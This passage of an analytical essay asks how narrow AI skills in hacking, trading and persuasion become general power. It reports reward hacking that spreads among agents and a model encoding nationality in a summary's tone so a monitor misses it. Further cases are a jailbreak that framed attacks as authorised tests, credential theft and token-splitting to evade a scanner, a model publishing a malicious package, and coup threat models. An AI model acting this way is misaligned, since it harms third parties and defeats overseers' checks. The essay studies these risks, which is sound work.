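Inoculation has the same weakness. Instructions similar in form to the one used in training can bring the bad behaviour back, even if they mean the opposite. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the strongest triggers put the model in an internal state close to the one the inoculation produced. Dubiński and colleagues also found cues that revived misalignment in the original control, a model trained on insecure code presented as educational, so the control was more misaligned than it had seemed.

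A model whose character depends on whether a prompt mentions fish doesn't seem to have one stable goal. That offers limited reassurance about a convertible skill such as hacking. A hacking agent works with code all day, so if insecure code triggers its worst behaviour, the trigger will nearly always be present.

### Learning to cheat

In these experiments, researchers deliberately trained models on bad answers. Developers could do something similar by accident, because models in training sometimes find ways to get a high score by exploiting flaws in how their work is marked, which is called reward hacking. If developers don't notice the flaw, training reinforces this behavior.

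*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites a November 2025 study of Anthropic's production training by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that reward hacking learned in training can spread to unrelated tasks. According to Dubiński and colleagues, later training with human feedback left a model that still misbehaved in some contexts. Anthropic has also used inoculation prompting in production training. One form tells the model that reward hacking is allowed, so that cheating is more compatible with being a good assistant.

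OpenAI's results were milder. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that reward hacked on real coding tasks, it didn't become broadly misaligned, but it was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Sabotaging oversight is closer to pursuing power than praising Nazis is, because it can leave a system freer to act, but it doesn't show what the system would do with that freedom.

Cheating can also spread without training. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass it. The instructions told the agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. Seven per cent of agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw a cheat marked "accepted", 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest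 work.

When a note in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent, so agents may have treated acceptance as permission. But many also copied cheats that had been rejected, which suggests that agents used the record partly to find a method that worked. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times that it saw an accepted cheat.

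Vaid then gave agents a new problem and an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70 per cent cheated on the new one, compared with 32 per cent of those that hadn't. This is bad behaviour in a new setting, though both problems were programming tasks with a faulty test. The evidence for a lasting goal is weaker. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39 per cent cheated, close to the 32 per cent without exposure. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

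The models' weights stayed fixed throughout, so seeing a cheat can't have changed their goals the way training might. The habit seems to have depended mostly on what was in the agent's current conversation. But such a habit can last if the agents' shared records are kept, and some of the Hugging Face attackers' methods did last.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a case in which agents working on mathematical proofs found one themselves. An agent discovered that it could make an unproven conjecture trivially true by redefining the symbols in the theorem. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the trick. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems. The agents were trying to get proofs accepted, so even here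 the cheating served a goal inside the domain.

### Training for approval instead of results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose a way to prevent some cheating even when nobody can detect it. The method in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action that leads to the highest total reward, including later rewards:

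*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

MONA counts only the reward for the present step, plus an approval score:

*r*₀ + *approval*₀

The approval score is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must give it without seeing the outcome. The agent can therefore learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. If an early step helps only because it sets up a later cheat, training gives the agent no credit for that help.

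Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that bad programs could pass them. The MONA model got lower scores in training, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided whether to lend using only the summary. The researchers had set up the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with concern. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality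 didn't catch this. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality.

The last setting was a simple game in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. An agent with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera with a box so that it could score twice, while the MONA agent pushed in only one box.

They also imagine developers training an agent to make money using a computer. The agent discovers that it can send ransomware by email. A scanner catches the malicious code, and the developers penalize the agent in training when the scanner raises an alarm. Under ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent wouldn't, because compressing the code wouldn't look any more useful to the overseer.

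This safety comes with some loss of capability. AlphaGo, the system that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, played a move in their second game that experts first took for a blunder. An agent that learns only what its overseer can appreciate would probably never find such a move. A company that wants the best AI trader or hacker would therefore have a reason to prefer ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems.

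MONA also doesn't stop cheating that takes only one step, such as writing a program that prints the expected answers. The approval has to be a real prediction. When the researchers instead based approval on what happened after a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision, the agent went back to hiding nationality in its summaries.

A more basic limit is that MONA only removes an incentive that training would otherwise create. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a character of its own might cheat in ways its training never encouraged. The emergent misalignment experiments suggest that a model can acquire the basis for such a character from its original training text, before anyone applies MONA.

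Approval also doesn't confine an agent to its domain. If an overseer thinks a trading agent should buy a data centre or hire a lobbyist, MONA will train the agent to do so. Whether the agent's skill becomes general power would then depend largely on what the overseer wanted.

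## What changes when a person with wider goals uses the system?

A person who uses a narrow system can supply the wider goal that the system lacks. For example, the owner of a trading program can decide that a change in the law is worth more than another year of trading, and use money from the account to hire a lobbyist.

On this route, a person first chooses an end, such as winning an election or building a missile, and the three steps from skill to general power follow. The system exercises its skill, then the person keeps the gains and uses them for that end, perhaps through an organisation. The system has to take part only in the second of these four steps, so its own goals can stay entirely inside its domain.

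The person also brings most of the other things a narrow system lacks. For example, an adult with a bank account already knows what lawyers do and can sign a contract to hire one. A person can therefore turn a system's narrow skill into general power even if the system is far simpler than the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### Renaissance Technologies

The hedge fund company Renaissance Technologies shows how owners' goals determine what a system is used for. Its founder, the mathematician Jim Simons, hired scientists to build computer models that look for patterns in prices and trade automatically. In *The Man Who Solved the Market*, Zuckerman (2019) puts the main fund's trading profits from 1988 to 2018 at more than $100 billion.

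One of those scientists was Robert Mercer, who came from IBM and later became joint chief executive. Simons and Mercer both grew rich from the same automated methods, and both made large political donations. OpenSecrets, which tracks campaign money in the United States, lists about $26 million from Simons in the 2016 elections, almost all of it for Democrats and their allies, and about $25 million from Mercer for Republicans and their allies.

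Their other spending differed too. Simons's foundation has long funded research in mathematics and science, and in 2023 it announced a $500 million gift to Stony Brook University. The New York Times reported in 2018 that Mercer had invested $15 million in Cambridge Analytica, a company that used Facebook users' data to target political messages.

Renaissance's models are narrow systems that forecast prices and place orders. Someone who knew every detail of them could not have predicted that their profits would help fund both sides of the same election.

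### North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts

Hacking can follow the same route, and North Korea's thefts of cryptocurrency are the largest known case. People planned and carried out these thefts, and there is little evidence of how much AI helped. The thefts are a useful example because governments have traced much of the path from the break-in to what the money pays for.

North Korea had its goal before it became skilled at stealing cryptocurrency. According to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), a report by eleven governments, it turned to cryptocurrency theft around 2017 because it needed foreign currency. Its economy was getting worse, and other countries had tightened sanctions over its nuclear and missile programmes. Cryptocurrency companies were growing fast and had weak security.

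The team counts at least $1.19 billion stolen in 2024. The US State Department puts the 2025 total at more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). Around 29 October 2026, North Korean hackers took more than $6 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. These official figures add up to over $9 billion in less than three years, excluding other thefts in 2026. TRM Labs, a company that analyses cryptocurrency transactions, estimates in *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* that the total since 2017 is $12.8 billion, including $7.4 billion in 2026.

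Most of the 2025 total came from one theft in February, when a North Korean group called TraderTraitor stole nearly $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. The hackers first approached a developer at Safe{Wallet}, the company that supplied Bybit's wallet software, probably by posing as recruiters and sending malicious code as a test for job applicants. They used the developer's computer to reach Safe{Wallet}'s internal network, and from there they changed what Bybit's staff saw on their screens. When the staff approved what looked like a routine transfer inside the company, they gave the hackers control of the wallet.

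The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team says the money supports North Korea's missiles and weapons of mass destruction, and that thefts brought in about a third of the country's foreign currency in 2024. North Korean officials have also used cryptocurrency directly in deals for military equipment and for copper, which goes into munitions. An FBI official quoted in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) likewise said that the regime relies on large thefts to fund its weapons programme.

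Money from different sources mixes in a state's accounts, so nobody can say which missile a particular theft paid for. But a government that gets a third of its foreign currency from theft can buy much more of what it values most, and weapons have long been among North Korea's top priorities.

Andariel, another North Korean hacking group, mainly does espionage and uses ransomware to pay for its own running costs, such as servers. Its hackers have much the same kind of skill as TraderTraitor's, but they put the ransom money back into hacking.

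### Turning stolen coins into money

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team stresses that thieves have to do more than steal cryptocurrency before they can buy much with it. They have to hide where the coins came from, because every transfer appears on a public record that investigators can use to follow stolen coins from one account (or "wallet") to the next. In most cases, they also have to find a broker who will exchange the coins for ordinary money.

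In a March 2024 theft, people with only the first skill kept almost none of what they stole. A North Korean developer working inside the online game Munchables altered its code and took cryptocurrency worth $62.5 million. The thieves then tried to move it to another network. Outside transfer services accepted at most 3 units of the currency at a time, so moving the roughly 17,400 stolen units would have taken about 5,800 transfers. The network's own service had no such limit but imposed a 14-day wait. The thieves cashed out $6,220, about one dollar in every 10,000, and gave the rest back the next day. Investigators concluded that the thieves knew how to write this kind of code but not how to launder money.

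TraderTraitor prepares better. After the Binance theft, the stolen coins passed through about 12,000 wallets in some 40,000 transactions, with a new wallet used every 25 seconds. An expert quoted in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) thought this was ordinary automation under human supervision rather than the work of an AI agent. Another researcher said the group usually passes stolen funds straight to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the risk that the coins are frozen.

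A thief who can't convert the proceeds may be able to pay someone who can, but this requires the right contacts and costs part of the money.

Even a well-prepared group can lose a large share of what it steals. By 23 November, US authorities had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion of the Binance money, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). If the theft was worth $6.3 billion, as Binance estimates, the thieves and their launderers can keep at most about 54 per cent. According to TRM Labs, the easiest part to stop was the money in cryptocurrencies that have a company behind them that can freeze coins. The day after the theft, the attackers still held $2.4 billion in coins that no company could freeze.

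Converting stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money also takes much longer than stealing it. Most of the money left Binance in about 20 minutes. The Bybit thieves had converted everything they stole by September 2025, up to seven months after they took it.

This limits how much hackers would gain from breaking in faster. Suppose, using invented figures, that breaking in takes 30 days and cashing out takes 200. An AI system that cut the break-in to 3 days would shorten the whole operation from 230 days to 203, about 12 per cent. The hackers could use the saved time to start another theft, but they would have to wait for the same brokers to cash out the new coins.

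### What AI has speeded up so far

North Korean hackers use AI, mostly for small parts of the work. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team reports that chatbots help them write convincing messages to their targets and code for malware, and that TraderTraitor has obtained accounts for ChatGPT and the Chinese system DeepSeek. Some security experts believe that AI also helped with the Binance theft, but Constantin (2026) notes in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* that nobody has confirmed this, despite the headline. Recent attacks have also involved weeks of manipulation and face-to-face meetings.

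The evidence is firmer for a scheme called FaceStealer, which the FBI and the Justice Department described in November 2026. The Korea Times' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 bil. worth of cryptocurrency* (2026) reports proceeds of $400 million over 18 months. The hackers take over someone's messaging account and invite that person's contacts to a video meeting. The other people on the screen are recordings of earlier victims or, in some cases, AI-generated videos of well-known figures in the industry. The hackers then pretend that the sound isn't working and send a "fix" that installs malware. They also record the new victim's face to use in the next meeting.

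Investigators obtained a warrant to seize more than 900 of these recordings and have interviewed many victims, so the method is unusually well documented. However, AI's share of the $400 million is not well documented. Most of the deception Greig describes relies on real recordings and stolen chat histories, and deepfakes appeared only in some meetings.

AI did much more in an espionage campaign that Anthropic described in its November 2025 report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group attacked about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

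The human operators chose the targets and connected Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to ordinary hacking tools. The agent then mapped the targets' networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found by its potential intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack, for example to approve the move from scanning a network to breaking into it.

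If people did only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many attacks. In practice they would probably manage fewer, because they had to check the agent's results. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. The 10 to 20 per cent figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and some security researchers complained that the company published too little technical detail for others to test it.

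Claude is a general model, which made it more useful to the spies but also harder to use. A simple program that scans for flaws will scan any network its user names. Claude is trained to refuse to help with attacks, so the spies told it that it worked for a security company doing authorised tests, and split the job into small requests that looked harmless on their own. Under those instructions, Claude was helping to protect the targets, and only the spies had the goal of spying on them.

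The campaign ended with access and data. To gain power from these, a government would still have to read the material, decide what it meant and act on it. Across the cases so far, AI has helped most with the second of the four steps:

| Step | Where AI or other automation helps | What still slows people down |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an end | Researching possible targets | Someone has to decide what is worth doing |
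| Exercising the skill | Messages, fake videos, malware, finding and exploiting flaws | False results, and targets who want to meet in person |
| Keeping the gains | Moving coins rapidly between wallets | Companies and governments that freeze them |
| Using the gains | Sorting stolen data | Brokers, banks, suppliers and the time they take |

### Obedient AI in place of people

Most of the remaining obstacles are people whose help the user needs or who resist what the user is doing. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could replace much of that help, allowing a very small group to take control of a country.

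Their argument starts from the fact that nobody can seize or hold a state alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep the government running and engineers to keep its systems working. Any of them may refuse, resign or warn the public. This has protected many countries, even from leaders who badly wanted more power. If AI systems could do these jobs well enough, a leader could replace the people with systems that obey, and their refusal would no longer matter much.

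Davidson and colleagues describe several ways people could use AI to gain power. A head of state could openly order that military and government AI systems obey one person. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train its models to serve that person's interests, and the models might still do so after governments and armies adopted them. A small group could also have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, designing weapons or hacking.

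Needing fewer people can make a plot much more likely to stay secret. Suppose a plot needs 100 people and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. If AI systems that never exposed the plot replaced 90 of those people, the chance would rise to 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent.

These systems might not be perfectly obedient, but they would still differ from 90 people because copies of one model tend to behave alike. If one helps with the plot, most of the others probably will too. If, in the extreme case, all 90 copies act as one and carry a single 5 per cent risk of exposure, the plot still has a 57 per cent chance of staying secret. The same similarity could protect a country if the model was trained to refuse, because the plotter would then lose the whole workforce at once.

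The figures are invented, and real plotters choose their accomplices carefully, so the risk for each person may be much lower than 5 per cent. The calculation also covers only secrecy, and a plot that nobody exposes can still fail if the army won't cooperate.

Davidson and colleagues are describing AI that carries out the later steps of the human route as well as the second, not a narrow system in the hands of an ambitious owner. Replacing soldiers, officials and engineers would take either general models or a great many specialised systems working together. Hacking would help a coup, for instance by disabling the communications of forces loyal to the government, but a system that could only hack couldn't then run the ministries.

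### Skilled, ambitious and not very powerful

An obvious objection is that many skilled hackers and traders already have wide ambitions, and some would like to change governments or reshape the economy, yet hardly any of them have much general power. If a convertible skill and a wider goal were enough, we should expect many more of them to control something important.

The objection doesn't refute the claim that turning a narrow skill into general power requires a goal beyond the domain, because the claim is only that such a goal is necessary. But the objection is a reason not to assume that a person with bad aims would become powerful just because they could use the system.

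People with wider goals sometimes lack another skill they need. The Munchables thieves, for example, had $62.5 million and couldn't spend it. Often, people lack an advantage over others. Traders compete with thousands of other traders, and a hacker's targets employ people who understand the same attacks. An AI system that everyone can buy might leave this balance roughly unchanged, although defenders could be slow to adopt it.

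North Korea is a harder case for the objection because it has turned stolen money into military strength, but it did so with the resources of a state. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team describes a national hacking programme nearly as sophisticated as those of China and Russia, and networks of agents and brokers in several countries. The weapons programmes that receive the money existed long before the thefts. A lone hacker who stole as much would have no missile engineers to pay. After billions of dollars in thefts, North Korea is still under sanctions and still depends on foreign launderers who take a cut.

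Davidson and colleagues could reply that they would expect this. The lone hacker lacks an organisation, and obedient AI could provide one. Recruiting a hundred trustworthy criminals is hard, but a person with enough computing power could run a hundred copies of a capable agent. One of them might be the laundering expert that the Munchables thieves needed.

This reply works well for labour and expertise, but less well where someone outside the organisation has to agree. A hundred agents can search for a broker who will accept stolen coins and write him very persuasive messages, but they can't make a coin's issuer unfreeze it or make an army accept the hacker as its commander. The people they need to persuade would also have AI agents.

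The objection therefore applies much more strongly to outsiders than to people who already run an institution. A president commands an army by law, and the head of an AI company controls its models and computers. Neither has to steal money, launder it and build an organisation from nothing. Their staff's ability to refuse orders is part of what restrains them, and obedient AI would weaken that restraint more than any other.

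## Can a narrow skill shift power when nobody intends it?

The argument's second premise is that a skill's gains are used outside its domain only when this serves someone's goal. North Korea wanted missiles, and Simons and Mercer wanted their candidates to win. But power can also shift by accident, as when a drought ruins one country's harvest and makes its neighbours relatively stronger.

A shift in who holds power is different from an agent gaining power that it can direct. After the drought, a neighbouring government can decide how to use its advantage, but the weather that caused the shift has no control over it. Power changing hands or disappearing is therefore not enough to refute the premise. A counterexample would need gains that someone or something used outside the domain in a way that served nobody's goal.

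### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet from a computer at MIT. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a user's help. This one broke into machines running a version of the Unix operating system by exploiting flaws in common network programs and guessing passwords. People at the time roughly estimated that it reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet.

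The worm used its access only to spread. It didn't delete files or steal data, and the damage came from the copying. When it reached a machine that already had a copy, it usually stopped, but about one time in seven it installed another anyway. A machine it reached 70 times could therefore end up with around ten extra copies competing for the processor and become too slow to use.

Morris apparently wanted to show how weak computer security was. In 1991 an appeals court upheld his conviction, ruling that prosecutors had to prove that he deliberately accessed the computers without permission, but not that he meant to stop people using them.

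The worm is consistent with the premise, since nobody used the access for anything further. Unlike Mayhem in the Cyber Grand Challenge, it had real access to other people's machines on an open network. But like Mayhem, it had no information about what those machines were for, so the fact that it went no further is little evidence about the effect of its goals. The owners lost the use of their computers without anyone else gaining it, so a system can do widespread harm even if it gives nobody general power.

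### Trading programs that learn to hold back

Trading programs can shift money towards their owners without anyone planning it. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which two programs trade a new asset each period. The simulation gives both programs the asset's eventual value. But buying pushes up the price, so each program's purchases reduce the other's profit.

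To illustrate the problem, suppose the asset is worth $12 more than its usual price, and each unit that either program buys raises the price by $1. If each buys 4 units, the price rises by $8, so each program makes $4 per unit, or $16 in total.

| Profit for the first program | Second buys 3 | Second buys 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First buys 3 | $18 | $15 |
| First buys 4 | $20 | $16 |

Each program earns more by buying 4, whatever the other does, so competition leads both to buy 4 and earn $16 each. If both bought 3, they would earn $18 each. Human traders could agree to do this, though the agreement might be illegal. Dou and colleagues gave the programs no way to communicate or see each other's orders, so the price was each program's only clue to what the other had done.

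The programs used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table with a score for every order size in every situation, where a situation consists of the previous price, the previous asset's value and the present asset's value. After a trade, the program updates the score of the order it placed:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + ρ × best score in the next situation)

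With α at 0.01, each trade has only a small effect on the score. With ρ at 0.95, the program gives later profits nearly as much weight as present ones. The programs mostly choose orders at random at first, then gradually shift to choosing whichever order has the highest score. The researchers ran 1,000 separate simulations, each lasting until neither program's strategy had changed for a million periods in a row.

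The market also contained traders who bought and sold at random. When their orders were small and many other investors paid no attention to short-term news, the price was a good guide to how aggressively the two programs had traded. The programs learned to hold back after a moderate price movement and to trade aggressively after a large one. When the researchers moved the price very slightly, nothing happened, but a larger move made both programs trade aggressively for about two periods.

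This pattern makes it unprofitable for one program to buy more than the other. In the simplified example, a program that buys 4 while the other buys 3 gains an extra $2 once. If both then buy 4 for two periods, it loses $2 each period. The simulated programs earned about 10 per cent more than they would have by competing, which is roughly three-quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel would earn. When the researchers hid the previous price from the programs, the extra profit disappeared.

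The programs also earned extra profit when the random orders were large, but for a different reason. If the random traders bought at the same time as a program, the price jumped and a large order lost a great deal. The program then gave large orders a low score and stopped trying them, so it never corrected the score for bad luck. When a lucky large order got too high a score, the program kept repeating it until the score fell back. Both programs ended up placing small orders, and each earned more because the other's orders were small. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

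The extra profit goes to the programs' owners, while everyone else faces a market where trades move prices more and prices are a poorer guide to what assets are worth. Competition law may not help them, because it focuses on communication or shared intent. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement and, according to the paper, there was none. The objection doesn't affect the finding about profits. But this was a simulation, and the effect weakened as the number of informed traders rose, so its size in real markets is uncertain.

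The experiment doesn't refute the premise either. The programs never spent their profits, and everything they did served a goal inside trading. Yet their owners would have more money, and so more general power, without having planned the cooperation that produced it or perhaps even known about it. This is technically consistent with the claim that general power requires wider goals, because the programs serve people who have such goals. But nearly everyone has goals outside trading, so almost any owner would meet that condition, and it doesn't explain why the money moved to them.

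### Persuasion tools

A program that is good only at persuasion could more directly affect who holds power. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) considers how such programs might entrench ideologies even if none of them made plans of its own.

The tools Kokotajlo describes include news feeds that select what people read, chatbots, and "coaches" that follow a conversation and suggest what to say next. Believers could use them on outsiders to win converts, and on one another to stay loyal. Larger groups would have more money and data, so they could build better tools, which would improve with use. Kokotajlo expected this to leave fewer ideologies, each more powerful and less likely to split. A reader suggested that the number of ideologies might stay the same but that each would become harder to leave. Kokotajlo accepted that he had perhaps overemphasized the number.

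A tool wouldn't have to be very persuasive to matter. Kokotajlo describes one that makes ideas spread 10 per cent faster. Suppose two movements start at the same size, and one grows by a factor 10 per cent larger than the other's in each round of recruiting. After 25 rounds it will be almost eleven times as big, unless its rival gets a similar tool.

Kokotajlo labelled the essay speculation. He expected the tools to improve slowly and defences against them to improve too. He thought there was a 5 per cent chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment.

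The essay's full title refers to "AI takeover without AGI or agency" (AGI means AI with general abilities like a person's). One reader couldn't see why a system without goals would want to take over. Kokotajlo replied that the phrase was a mistake and that he no longer remembered why he had written it. He thought he might have written it because, if people used AI tools to impose an ideology on the world, the tools would in a sense be directing everybody without being agents or generally intelligent.

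In the same discussion, he imagined people who, as a joke, use a persuasion tool to make themselves want as many paperclips as possible. It works, so they keep using it to make sure they never lose the desire, and then they set out to conquer the world for paperclips. He considered this very unrealistic, but thought many people would use such tools to become more faithful to beliefs they already held.

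The people in both cases have goals beyond persuasion, and they do the planning and fighting themselves. Both cases are therefore versions of the human route to general power, and neither refutes the premise. But the paperclip story shows a gap in the argument, which doesn't account for where users' goals come from. A persuasive system with no wider goal could give its users one, and they would then use its skill to pursue it.

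A feed that a company trains only to keep people reading is a harder case. Suppose angry posts hold readers' attention longest, and the feed gradually builds a large following for an angry politician. The company wants advertising revenue, and the politician may not know how the feed works. Using the following to win an election would serve the politician's goal, as the premise requires. But the politician gained the following, and so the chance to win, before anyone used the feed for a political purpose.

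### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose influence in many parts of society at once. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that small improvements in AI could cause this without a sudden takeover.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on human labor and support. Companies need workers, and governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Culture has had a similar limit, since a way of life that stopped people from supporting themselves would not have lasted. AI systems could remove these constraints by taking over one job at a time. One system might assess loans, another draft regulations and another write songs, each doing exactly what its owner asked. Each could be narrow, but together they would cover a wide range of work,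 like Drexler's collection of services.

Suppose that human work produces 60 per cent of a country's income. A general strike would threaten much of the government's revenue, so the government would have a strong reason to negotiate. If automation reduced the share to 5 per cent, the government could ignore the strikers and lose little revenue.

Losses in one area could cause losses in another. People with less income have less influence over politicians, who then have less reason to protect that income. AI-generated media could make it harder for people to organise against the change. A company that keeps its human managers may also lose business to one that replaces them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each system follow its developer's intentions would not be enough to prevent these losses, which could become permanent.

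*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes published online, questions whether everyone would lose power. Even if people no longer earned wages, somebody would still own the companies and computers. Income from them would go to human owners unless AI systems could own property, and even then governments could tax the systems' earnings. Perhaps a few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies. Truthful AI advisers would tell them if they were about to lose control, and they would have good reason to cooperate to prevent it.

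The notes therefore argue that the convincing versions of the scenario either depend on misaligned AI or end with a small group of people holding power. Their guess is that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Defenders of the scenario reply that investors already know little about what their companies do, and that even owners who know what is happening may be unable to stop it. A chief executive who ends a harmful practice may just lose customers to competitors who continue it. This reply is more convincing for thousands of competing companies than for a few dozen leaders, who could bargain directly. The two sides also use "aligned" differently. A system that does what its developer wants could still contribute to a result that is bad for most people.

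Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, separately objects that in the scenario every feedback loop makes the loss worse and nobody puts up serious opposition. People have often resisted or redirected new technologies, and Jedlička expects AI to provoke political movements and conflict too. That makes a smooth decline less likely, but resistance might still fail if the government no longer needed the people resisting. Persuasion tools like those Kokotajlo describes could weaken resistance further.

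According to the notes, markets and competition could give a few people a great deal of general power without anyone trying to seize control. The premise would still be true of each decision along the way, since a company that replaces its workers wants lower costs and a minister who consults an AI system wants better advice.

Gradual disempowerment is therefore a different harm from the one in the claim, where a system or its user gains power that they can direct. Keeping every system's goals inside its domain would do little to prevent gradual disempowerment, because it doesn't require any system to have wider goals.

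## Is convertibility mainly a misalignment problem or a misuse problem?

Either an AI system or its user can direct the gains from a convertible skill, so misalignment and misuse are both dangers. They need different precautions. A user who wants to rob a bank could still use a system trained to care only about its task, and a system could break into a bank unasked even if its users had been checked.

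For a narrow system, the main danger is misuse. Mayhem couldn't represent any use outside its contest for the access it gained, and Renaissance's models can't spend money on lobbying, so only a person could turn what they produce into general power. The question is harder for a general model assigned to hack or trade, because it might turn that access or money into power itself.

### What each answer assumes

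The case for misuse doesn't depend on how training shapes a model's goals. Some people want to steal, spy or seize power, and some of them will get hold of a capable system that does what they ask. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog points out that a hostile state doesn't have to wait for a model to develop a malicious goal, because the state supplies one. Making a system more faithful to its users doesn't weaken this case, and may give criminals a more dependable tool.

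Developers can turn such people away, but only while they control the model. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can run it out of the developer's sight and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The same comment cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that the leading public models are about as good at hacking as closed models from four to seven months earlier. With that lag, if a company gave a strong hacking model only to vetted users in January, anyone might be able to download a similar one between May and August. According to the comment, the estimate may not hold for the newest models.

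The misuse case is weakest on what happens after the system has finished its task. An AI system that was only good at stealing wouldn't have helped the Munchables thieves cash out.

The argument that convertibility is mainly a misalignment problem assumes more about the system. The system must have some reason to use its skill outside its assignment, be able to do so, and not be stopped in time. But this kind of harm doesn't require a malicious person, so something could go wrong during any harmless task. Suppose people give AI agents 10 million tasks a day, and one task in a million leads an agent to break into something. That makes ten break-ins a day, and vetting users wouldn't prevent any of them.

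Some evidence suggests that ordinary tasks can have this effect. The comment on Redwood Research's blog describes a case from OpenAI's documentation in which GPT-5.6 Sol was trying to keep a routine data process running. It searched hidden stores of login credentials and moved some of them between machines without permission. In another case, a model was trying to fetch private solutions from a testing system when a scanner spotted its access token. The model split the token into disguised pieces and put them back together when it needed them. OpenAI said the behaviour described for GPT-5.6 Sol was rare and might not carry over to the public product.

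These models sought access to complete their current tasks, so the cases are weaker evidence that a system would keep power after its task ended.

### What has happened so far

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, reviewed incidents from the summer of 2026 in which AI models acted against real systems without authorisation. Its review, *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), covers the Hugging Face attack and two other groups of cases.

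One group of incidents came from Anthropic, which reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which Claude models had reached the open internet. Across the six, the models broke into the live systems of three outside organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, but this rate may greatly understate how often a model will break in when it can. For example, if only 600 of the runs had a route to the internet, the rate among those would be one in 100.

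In one of the Anthropic cases, Claude Mythos 5 was working on a hacking exercise when it found instructions telling developers to install a software package that didn't exist. It published a package for them to install, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on fifteen computers belonging to people who had nothing to do with the test. To publish it, the model needed an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. It tried to get money to pay for a number and failed, then found a free email service. The hacking task gave the model a use for money, but only as a means of finishing the task.

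Whether this Claude model was misaligned is debatable. Its instructions stated that it was in a simulation with no internet access. It reasoned that the attack would be "not okay" on the real internet, then decided that its surroundings were simulated. A system with exactly the goals its developers intended might have made the same mistake, though a more cautious one would have stopped when unsure.

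The other group came from the UK AI Security Institute, which recorded 17 unsanctioned actions during its own hacking tests. An agent running on Mythos 5 took 15 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. IST judged that the agents in all these incidents were focused on finishing their tasks, or appearing to finish them, rather than on any broader goal.

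OpenAI has begun to publish its own cases. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour over the previous six months.

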